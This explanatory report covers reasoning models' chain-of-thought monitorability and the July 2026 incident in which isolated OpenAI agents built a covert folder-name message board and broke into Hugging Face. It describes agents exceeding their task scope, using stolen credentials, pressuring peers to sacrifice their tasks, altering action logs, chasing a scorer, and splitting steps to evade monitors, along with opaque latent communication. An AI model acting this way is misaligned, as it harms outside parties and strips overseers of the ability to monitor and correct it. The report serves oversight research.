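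Experimenters can also look for hidden meaning by changing the wording of the reasoning. Anthropic replaced Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model solved them just as well. If words in the reasoning had carried private meanings, the paraphrase would probably have lost them and caused some wrong answers. Lanham and colleagues got a similar result in 2023 with a model that had not been through this kind of training, so the newer test is better evidence about drift, although it covers only mathematics.

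Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview gains a little when meaningless filler, such as a repeated "1 2 3", replaces its own reasoning, although rows of dots did not help the models that Wei, Lanham and their colleagues tested. The extra tokens give the network more forward passes to do calculations in parallel, but don't let it build a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Anthropic therefore considers this a much smaller risk than a private code. The company has little trust that any model describes its reasoning completely. It makes the narrower claim that if Mythos Preview's text doesn't legibly discuss a topic, the model is probably not reasoning about it in more depth than one forward pass allows.

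### Whether models can shape their reasoning when asked

All of these pressures act through training, but a model might also disguise its reasoning during a single task if it had the motive and the ability. Controllability measures how well a model can shape its chain of thought when told to. It does not measure motive, so a high score does not mean that the model is hiding anything.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test suite called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. The problems include graduate-level science, repairs to real software and tool use. An instruction might be to write only in lower-case letters, to avoid certain words that the problem naturally calls for, or to end every sentence with a given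 word. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply.

The 13 reasoning models in the study mostly failed. No current frontier model scored above 15.4%. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest, at 0.1%, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 36.1%. The models generally understood the instruction. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR" (a logical operation), used it repeatedly, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times.

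The same models followed comparable instructions about their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. Training had taught them to follow users' instructions in their answers, but little of that carried over to their reasoning. At least for this skill, that is evidence against the idea that whatever developers train into the answer automatically appears in the chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's higher score fits Greenblatt's suspicion that Anthropic's models separate reasoning and answers less sharply, though a single model is very weak evidence.

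Three factors changed the scores:

| Factor | Effect on controllability |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Rose in two families of open-weight models, but levelled off at larger sizes |
| Longer reasoning | Fell |
| More reinforcement learning | Fell by more than a factor of ten during the training of OLMo-3-7B on mathematics |

Simple arithmetic may account for part of the fall with length. If a model obeys the instruction in 99% of its sentences and its slips are independent, it has an 82% chance of getting through 20 sentences without a slip, but only a 13% chance of getting through 200. An agent trying to keep a plan out of a long chain of thought would face the same odds, so length offers real protection. A reward for brevity could therefore leave monitors less to read and make what remains easier for the model to control.

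The result for OLMo-3-7B suggests that reinforcement learning on correct answers removes what keeps a model's reasoning in ordinary English, but also makes the model worse at arranging that reasoning for someone else's benefit. OpenAI doesn't know why controllability is low.

The Decoder reports that telling models someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. The experimenters also searched automatically for prompts that would make models more controllable. The prompts they found worked on the instructions used in the search but transferred poorly to new ones, such as an instruction to leave out the spaces between words.

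Writing in lower case is a different skill from concealing a plan. A model could be poor at controlling typography but good at leaving out one topic, or the reverse. OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would use models that pursue bad goals of their own accord and see whether they could keep those goals out of the text. The company treats the score as an early warning and began to report it with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which controlled 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters. Within months, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for its predecessor, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

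### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The simplest remedy is to hide the chain of thought from anything that computes a reward. The grader receives the answer, the actions and their results. Monitors can still read the reasoning, but their verdicts don't affect the reward. OpenAI describes this as an ongoing commitment for its frontier reasoning models. Anthropic says that it doesn't train against monitors that read chains of thought or activations, though it reports two exceptions for Mythos Preview. In one, which was deliberate, filters with access to the reasoning helped select some of the training examples taken from earlier models' transcripts.

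The drawback of this remedy is that a grader without access to the reasoning will reward some cheating it could otherwise have caught. For example, if the shop's agent rewrites the failing test, the grader can't tell from the action log alone whether it was cheating. A developer who won't use the reasoning for grading has to prevent or detect cheating in some other way, such as locking the test files or keeping a second set of tests hidden from the agent. This is easier for programs than for essays or business plans, which may not be testable in this way. Korbak and colleagues point out that process supervision could help with such hard-to-evaluate tasks.

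Hiding the reasoning from graders also doesn't keep it readable. DeepSeek-AI made R1's reasoning easier to read by rewarding words in the target language, which meant grading the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* goes further and calls for training objectives that directly target causal importance and verifiability. These goals should arguably be treated differently from a penalty on bad intentions. A reward for English words is the same for "I'll rewrite the test" as for an innocent sentence of equal length, so it gives the model no direct incentive to leave the admission out. A reward for reasoning that a checker finds convincing is riskier, since a cover story can be convincing too.

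### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

Anthropic's second exception was a technical error that gave the code that computed rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating computers through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down or to keep secrets.

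Redwood Research counts two earlier lapses. In one, a separate error exposed the reasoning to graders in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, concentrated near the end of training. In the other, graders saw Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because the company had not decided whether to prevent this. Redwood argues that a few hours of checking would have revealed the larger error. The arithmetic supports this, because 100 random samples would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing an error that affects 8% of episodes. The smaller error affected fewer than 1 episode in 10,000, so 100 samples would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. To find faults that rare, Redwood suggests an automated check that changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and tests whether the reward changes.

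The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect when graders had seen a model's reasoning, ran it over past training and found that this had happened with several of its recent models. In GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that substantial harm to monitorability was unlikely. It asked Redwood Research staff to comment on a draft, and Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the conclusion.

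OpenAI's main evidence was that giving the grader access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the scores it gave, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and saw no effect on the score. The reviewer accepts that this rules out a large effect, but not a small one in an important place. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marks it down only in those. They would make up 15 in every million attempts overall (the review says 150, a multiplication error). The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without losing it, and its other reasoning would stay the same.

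A stable monitorability score would not rule this out. When OpenAI deliberately penalised a model for mentioning three topics, only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop. OpenAI also reported experiments in which even larger amounts of grading did not change features such as how confident the reasoning sounds. The reviewer found these experiments persuasive for the features they measured, but noted that a rare admission may respond to training at a different speed from a general tone. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had taught the models to suppress such admissions at about 3%, and said that OpenAI's evidence had removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

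Redwood Research warns against concentrating on these accidents, because spillover from graded answers may well have done more damage. Inheritance from earlier models may have too. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so a habit of leaving things out can persist after the reward that produced it is gone, and a developer can't fix it by correcting the grader in the current run. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview learned early in training from the transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

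### Safety cases for training runs

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI proposed making rules like these a condition of training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes the same rigour hard to achieve.

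Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers following them should also clean up training tasks so that reward hacks earn nothing, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and store transcripts where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

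By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process and said that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. If the monitorability score falls partway through a run, a developer that tests during training, and not only at the end, can go back to an earlier version of the model, as Korbak and colleagues suggest, and give up whatever abilities the later training had added.

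## What messages between agents reveal

The monitors and training safeguards described so far deal with one agent's reasoning at a time. Agents that work together also have exchanges in which one asks for something, another supplies it and others act on it. During the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, agents' messages recorded such exchanges. METR and a colleague from Redwood Research compared these messages with the agents' raw reasoning, so the case shows what can be learned from each.

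The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a software flaw that the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks appear to have no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

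OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal store. An agent could create a folder there whose name the others could see, and the agents began to use folder names as messages. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

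### Requests, roles and the spread of an idea

The first message on the main board appeared at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part. METR sorted what they wrote with simple text patterns:

| Kind of message | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
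| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as claims and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

The files took up most of the space. Agents had to cut each one into pieces short enough for a folder name, so 5,161 files filled nearly a million entries.

Many messages name a sender and a recipient, so the investigators could follow a request through the group. The agent that opened the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. On 9 July it posted there about a Hugging Face dataset that might be useful but required the owner's approval. The next morning an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them. Early on 11 July, 38148c got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. Another agent reproduced the result and posted instructions, and an agent called MARB051 dropped its other work to organise the new project.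 Participation among the 533 agents then active rose from about 20% to over 90%. No single agent's action log contains this whole sequence.

The messages also show how agents divided the work. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget introduced itself and asked for notes. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings. This successor handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that led back to the successor. Some agents looked for others that had little budget left and persuaded them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the rest.

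The agents developed rules about who could change shared files, using words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner". When one file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, another agent announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. But a different agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a riskier plan. Someone who read only the announcement might conclude that the group had agreed. METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped, because the agents never found a general way to fool the test's scorer during the period METR studied.

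The spread of personal mailboxes shows why investigators need to read agents' reasoning as well as their messages. On 9 July an agent created a folder for messages to itself and announced it, but nobody ever posted there. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E made an inbox because the main list had grown too long. In its reasoning, it described this as a new convention, so METR believes that it had the idea independently. Eight hours after that, another inbox appeared, and within about seven minutes an agent that had looked inside it wrote in its reasoning that it would do the same. By 13 July, METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes. Judging by the folders' dates alone, a single idea would seem to have passed from agent to agent, but at least two agents had probably invented it separately.

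### Harmless runs in a harmful project

On the evening of 11 July, one of the agents read four files in a public Hugging Face dataset. According to OpenAI, the files held data from servers that the agents had compromised. The agent did not access Hugging Face's production servers, and a monitor that checked its actions would have found downloads of public files.

Another agent, 53927, tried something that could crash its working environment, and its transcript ended right afterwards. The board shows that agent 62370 had urged it to volunteer for the test so that others could learn from the result. When 53927 didn't report back, other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone against repeating the experiment. Without the board, this would look like one failed run among thousands.

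A monitor that read the whole run of the shop's agent would have caught it copying, packing and sending a customer list over three days. When agents split these steps between them, each run may contain just a single step that is permitted on its own, so a monitor has to connect the runs. It can use the agents' messages to work out which runs belong together.

An agent's own account of the group can also be wrong. After other agents had answered its first message, PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. METR thinks the agent did not fully understand that it had inspired the others. The order of the messages shows that they wrote after it did, although a smaller board had already existed elsewhere in the package store for about five hours.

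### Motives that only the reasoning could show

OpenAI's report explains the agents' downloads of private datasets from Hugging Face as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. METR came to a different conclusion after AI readers examined the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour. The readers recorded every motive an agent expressed, and found that 97 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. When the readers had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

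The agents had already worked out how to produce their flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI did not use such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags without the attack. Much of the attack therefore resulted from this mistaken belief about grading. One message hints at the belief by calling the scorer "STRICT_CAUSAL", but the agents explained in their reasoning what they thought the phrase meant and why it worried them. METR did not have time to check the motive labels carefully and warns that the two main motives were often hard to separate.

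The reasoning also shows that many agents knew the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some reasoned that this was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. The messages could not have revealed this, because an agent that considers alerting someone and then drops the idea sends no message about it.

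In one case, the agents' messages and reasoning were both useful. An agent had found email credentials in a computing environment that the agents had hacked, and it asked the board for consent before writing to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first complied. The objecting agent's reasoning shows that it regarded the email as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. But it was using the same hacked environment itself, so the veto shows that it observed one particular limit but is weak evidence of how it behaves in general.

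Agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts had a motive to disguise their reasoning, but METR's search found no sign that they tried. The investigators aren't sure why, but guess that it has to do with OpenAI's effort to avoid training on chains of thought. The agents may have known about this effort, or training may have left them unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning. The agents may also have drawn on the ExploitGym paper or on general knowledge of how such scorers work. If training is the explanation, keeping graders away from the reasoning helped the investigation, but one incident isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

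### A message word by word

Because a message had to fit into a folder name, agents left out small words and joined the rest with underscores. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Its parts mean the following:

- **zz** puts the message near the top of the list, because the agents' usual tool sorted folder names in reverse alphabetical order.
- **HELP** marks a request.
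- **PHASEONE** is short for PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer, the program that the agent had to attack.
- **ARV010841** is the flaw that it had to use.
- **NO_CONSUMER** means that no other part of the program uses, or consumes, the output of the faulty code, so the flaw cannot lead to the flag.
- **SEEK_IDEA** asks for suggestions.

In ordinary English, the agent might have written, "I need help with PhaseOne and flaw ARV010841. Nothing in the program uses the output of the faulty code. Does anyone have an idea?" METR could explain the message because it had the agent's transcript, in which the agent had already concluded that its task was impossible. Someone who had only the message would understand "help" and "idea" but might well think "consumer" meant a customer. METR observes that other agents often understood such messages immediately, even when they seemed to contain too little context.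 It suggests that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

Even investigators with access to the transcripts could misread a label. One request begins "zzASK_V8BIGINT392B_FROM_V8REG_OS1608", and METR gives the sender's name as V8REG_OS1608. But the sender asks for replies to V8REG, and a note that METR dates to 21:13 contains the label "OS2113", so "OS1608" is probably a time, 16:08. The mistake is harmless here, but it could lead someone counting senders to count one agent as several.

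The agents also gave familiar words new meanings. An agent called itself "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag in a way it expected the scorer to reject. To persuade a reluctant volunteer, a recruiter wrote, "you are firstflagPOISONED so NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". METR believes "oracle" means the information the experiment would produce. The recruiter was arguing that the volunteer had nothing to lose, because it could no longer pass its own task, and that the result would help hundreds of others. A monitor that searched for alarming words would find "poisoned" but miss the pressure on another agent to give up its task. METR says it could not work out some other phrases.

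### Shorthand and drift from English

Agents' messages had already drifted away from English by 2017, when Lewis, Yarats and colleagues published *Deal or No Deal?*. They trained pairs of agents to negotiate in text over how to divide books, hats and balls, with each agent given its own private values for the items. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiations, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for the value of what they obtained. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to update both agents, the agents' text diverged from human language. To prevent this, they kept one agent fixed and continued to train the other on human dialogues as well.

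Accidental wording can take hold in messages between agents, as it can in chains of thought rewarded only for right answers, and two agents can learn it together. Suppose one agent happens to write "ball ball ball" and its partner happens to give it three balls. If both learn from that success, repeating a word can become a way to state a number. Leaving the partner untrained helps prevent this, because a partner that understands only human-style English won't learn the new meaning.

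The board's shorthand probably has a different origin. On 12 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run wrote its request in a file, where it had room for a sentence: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In July the agents were writing folder names, which had a length limit, and this change of medium may explain much of the difference in style. The July runs were also evaluations, in which agents could pick up conventions such as mailboxes by reading each other's messages, without further training.

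Training may still have contributed. OpenAI reports that the research model had trained while agents were using an earlier message board. It later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that unauthorised communication stayed about as common throughout, but more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, increased sharply. The review measured what agents communicated, so it does not show whether their language became harder to read.

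Experimenters could test this by adapting the rewording test that Lanham and colleagues used on chains of thought. They would rewrite the messages as full English sentences and see whether the recipients still acted the same way. If they did, the shorthand would be an inconvenience that a longer message limit and a glossary could mostly remove. If they didn't, the original wording might carry something the translation had lost, and a glossary would give readers false confidence.

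### Checking the messages against the transcripts

The messages helped METR discover that it was missing most of the transcripts. OpenAI had first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 of them concerned the attack on Hugging Face. It could trace only three of these 15 to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

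METR then traced another 100 random messages. An AI reader matched 93 of them to the exact action that produced them. For most of the rest, it identified the author but not the action, often because the transcript ended too early or a restart had erased part of it. It could not find the author of one message. (The categories in METR's breakdown add up to 101, so one message may be counted twice.) If 5% of all messages had come from agents outside the collection, a random sample of 100 would include one or none of those messages only about 4% of the time. This supports METR's estimate that the collection includes the agents that wrote well over 95% of the activity on the board.

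The sample came only from the main board, but agents also communicated elsewhere in the package store, on outside services and through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within the store. METR considers this plausible but did not check it carefully. The investigators saw almost nothing from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the store with a new copy without the earlier messages.

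The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened. METR estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock, for example after asking the computer for the date. In a test on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the test over-represented stretches with many clock readings, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Where there are few readings, investigators need other evidence to decide which of two agents had an idea first.

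Anyone could post on the board under any name, so METR initially did not know whether each name belonged to one agent. With the larger set of transcripts, it could trace nearly every message it looked for and became more confident that a name usually belonged to one agent. But on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. That day some agents began to sign messages cryptographically, which lets a reader check that the same key-holder wrote them. However, METR found only 429 signed messages, and at least one agent apparently acted on a signature without checking it. After a restart, one agent found messages that it had written but did not remember sending.

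METR found clear signs that at least 96 transcripts contained altered records of actions. In every case it detected, the alterations were only small tests. OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors.

### Errors by the AI readers

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much for the investigators to read themselves. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people could check only part of it.

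Some of the AI readers' mistakes were simple. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that had considered alerting people returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most such errors, and expects that other errors remain.

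The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the board had approved the change, even though those agents were carrying out the attack.

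The investigators had another reason to be cautious about GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, because the model had taken part in the attack. They saw no case of it lying but could not rule this out. A different model would have been a useful comparison, although it might have understood less of the shorthand.

The two published reports can also be checked against each other. METR writes that 38148c found two working Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 on 10 July. OpenAI's list of events gives 14 valid ones at 9:41. METR published its report without having seen OpenAI's. The difference doesn't change the course of events, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on small details in either account.

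METR's conclusions about motive depend on the agents' reasoning, to which outsiders have little access. The investigators included more than 100 excerpts from raw chains of thought in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others and marked the parts it wasn't sure it had understood. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. The public report prints many messages nearly in full, so outsiders can check what agents asked of each other more easily than why they asked it.

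### When OpenAI noticed the messages

Agents began leaving each other messages in the package store on 12 May. In a shorter account, OpenAI says it had not enabled communication between agents in many of these training environments. According to its technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The programmer Simon Willison notes in a timeline of the incident that OpenAI started training a highly persistent experimental model on 11 June, which could benefit from messages left by earlier models.

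On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into other systems, and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store, and OpenAI investigated, repaired the flaw and moved to a new copy of the store. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved the problem. OpenAI's technical report adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

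The final alarm also came from outside the messages, when on 19 July a security tool detected unusual requests to the system that manages identities and permissions. The next day, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. Staff then disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages. METR's copy of the board dates from the same day. People had noticed the board at least twice before the attack, but OpenAI's report doesn't describe anyone reading it systematically until afterwards.

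A monitor that understood the messages could have given useful warning, though people would have needed software to keep up with them. A little over two days passed between the first message on the main board and the first disclosure of private data from a Hugging Face server. The agents posted the Hugging Face credentials about 19 hours before that disclosure.

But a simpler alarm could have worked without anyone understanding the messages. OpenAI meant these agents to be isolated, so any exchange between them was a sign that something had failed. The package store's other contents were also suspicious. Of its 20 million or so entries, roughly 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. From a sample of the rest, METR estimated that over 90% related to cheating on cyber tasks and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. An engineer who opened a few dozen entries at random would probably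 have seen the problem.

When agents are supposed to communicate, a monitor has to judge the content of their messages, because the existence of messages is not a warning sign. OpenAI trains its frontier models to communicate through an official collaboration tool. A developer that provides such a tool can record the author, recipient and time of every message when the agent sends it. METR had to reconstruct these details afterwards. Agents might still open a second channel, as these agents did, so the developer would also need to monitor the systems they share.

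OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because agents discussed the attack openly in their reasoning, but it concerns an incident that OpenAI had already studied in detail. Staff also have to act on an alert. The alert on 27 June was genuine, but the staff who traced it to the message board let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

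## Reasoning and messages that are not in words

OpenAI's claim that its monitors would have caught the July attack early depends on agents writing down their plans. But a model can also carry reasoning from step to step in its activations without ever writing it as text. Researchers call this opaque reasoning, or sometimes neuralese. Every language model does some of it, because it runs dozens of layers of computation before producing each token. Some newer designs let a model do much more of it between tokens, and others let agents pass activations to each other instead of messages.

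### Feeding an activation back in place of a token

Coconut, a method from Hao and colleagues' *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), lets a model reason without choosing a token at each step. The model takes its last layer's activation as its next input, repeats this a set number of times, and then starts writing. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in stages. It first learned from full written solutions, and each later stage replaced one more written step with fed-back activations.

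On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require a search through linked statements, Coconut got 97% right, compared with 77.5% for the same model with a written chain of thought. It generated about 14 tokens per puzzle instead of 49. On the school word problems in GSM8K, it got 34% right, compared with 43% for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues found that one activation could keep several possible next moves open, which helps in a search, whereas a written token commits the model to one. Training was slow because each activation has to be computed before the next step can start. With written text, a developer can train on every position at once.

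This design doesn't limit how long the unwritten chain can grow. A 60-layer model that fed back 300 activations would run 18,000 layers in sequence, as many as it would while writing 300 tokens, but it would produce no text for anyone to read.

### Looping layers several times per token

A looped transformer, also called a model with recurrent depth, runs the same block of layers several times on each token before it writes anything, feeding the block's output back in as input each time. Sebastian Raschka, who thinks the excitement about the idea is overdone, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. It works like a 44-layer model but stores the parameters of only 22 layers.

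The most obvious saving is therefore in memory. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* suggests that 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as 200 separate ones and cost less to run. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that looped models have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The saving in computing power depends on which models are compared, since running 22 layers twice takes as much arithmetic as running 44 layers once.

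Huginn, an experimental 3.5-billion-parameter looped model, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could run 64 in use. Extra loops raised its scores on reasoning benchmarks, up to about the computing load of an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model. Later models have used fewer loops. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest looped model so far in the academic literature at 20 billion parameters, uses two. These last figures come from the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, whose author had an AI model summarise the literature, so they deserve some caution.

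A looped model still writes a token after each set of loops, and it carries nothing from one token to the next that an ordinary transformer would not. GPT-6 Astra, the model Kahn's article is about, writes chains of thought, and OpenAI has published examples. Kahn's statement that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer is therefore too strong.

### Passing cached states between agents

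For every token at every layer, a transformer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in its KV cache so that later positions can use them without recomputing them. When agents exchange text, the recipient has to build its own cache from the message. If the sender passes on its cache instead, the recipient can skip that step, and no text message is sent.

In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu and colleagues connected pairs of models through their caches. The sender reads the question, then a small trained network converts the sender's cache into a form the recipient can use and merges it with the recipient's own. The recipient then writes the answer. These pairs were about 3% to 5% more accurate than pairs that exchanged text, and answered about twice as fast.

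*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou et al., 2025) introduces LatentMAS, which needs no extra training. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic and a refiner feed their own activations back as input, much as Coconut does, and pass their caches to the next agent. Only the fourth agent, the solver, writes text. The paper reports that LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than the systems it was compared with, used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and answered about four times as fast.

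If the shop's two agents worked like this, the sentence "Please check whether any other file compares an order total with 50" would not exist. The owner could see from the action log that the helper had searched the code, but not what the first agent had asked for. The owner also couldn't tell whether the helper had received anything else, such as the contents of a customer file the first agent had opened.

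Opaque serial depth, the measure of unwritten chains described earlier, can miss this. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) notes that agents could share parts of their caches in worrying ways with hardly any increase in depth. If the agents are copies of one model, numbers cached at the sender's 20th layer can feed only the layers above the 20th in the recipient, just as they would within a single agent. The chain of steps therefore does not restart from the first layer, even though a great deal of information may have passed between the agents.

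### Two ceilings on what a model can leave unwritten

Suppose a model loops all of its 60 layers four times. If each layer counts as one step, it can take about 240 sequential steps before it writes a token, instead of 60. The approximation by Sheffield and colleagues gave 86 elementary operations per layer for a model of this kind, so the longest chain it can run before writing a token grows from 5,160 operations to 20,640. They found no open-source reasoning model above 17,000 operations.

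The amount of information that can pass at each step is also limited. One token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. An activation of 8,192 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, which equals the vocabulary size only by coincidence. That is the capacity of about 7,700 tokens, or nearly 13 pages of text.

Neither figure measures how much a model thinks, because a loop may only refine what the previous one produced. A commenter on the forum post about Astra logged Ouro after every loop and reported that the output stayed the same for more than 95% of tokens. Too many loops can also make performance worse. In one set of experiments with small looped models, performance fell between three and six loops and collapsed at nine.

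An activation's 131,072 bits don't all carry separate ideas, because many of its numbers vary together, the last digits of each may be little more than rounding noise, and the layers that receive it respond to only some of the differences between activations. Tokens also carry much less information than their maximum. In the example of "free delivery starts at fifty", the model gave "euros" a probability of 70%, so the word added only log₂(1 ÷ 0.7), or about half a bit, to what a reader with the same expectations already knew.

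The ceilings are more useful for showing what a design rules out. A message of ten tokens carries at most 170 bits, far too few for the names of 1,000 customers unless the recipient already has a list that the message can refer to. At 16 letters per name and 8 bits per letter, the names take up 128,000 bits. They would just fit into one activation, although nobody has shown that a model could pack them in.

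### The case for leaving words

In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) accept that text helps people interpret and oversee agents, but argue that it also limits the agents, because language models compute in high-dimensional vector spaces that don't match the meanings available in human language. They argue that information is lost and behaviour drifts each time one agent turns its internal state into words and another turns those words back into an internal state.

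For instance, the shop's first agent writes that the fault is "probably" in the comparison with 50. "Probably" could mean 55% confidence or 95%, and the helper may assume a different level of confidence than the first agent had. Such a misreading matters little in one exchange but could add up over hundreds.

Zhou and colleagues also object that training models to predict the next token does not teach them to keep to a role, recognise where their task ends or keep track of which agents depend on their work. They ask whether developers should build models from the start for structured communication and shared intentions.

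Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS give some support to the argument about lost information, but their gains come from benchmarks with known answers, which don't measure what overseers lose. The complaint about training is a weaker reason to abandon words, since developers could train agents to keep to their roles and still have them write in English. Drift is also easier to repair in text, because an engineer can look for the sentence where two agents began to misunderstand each other.

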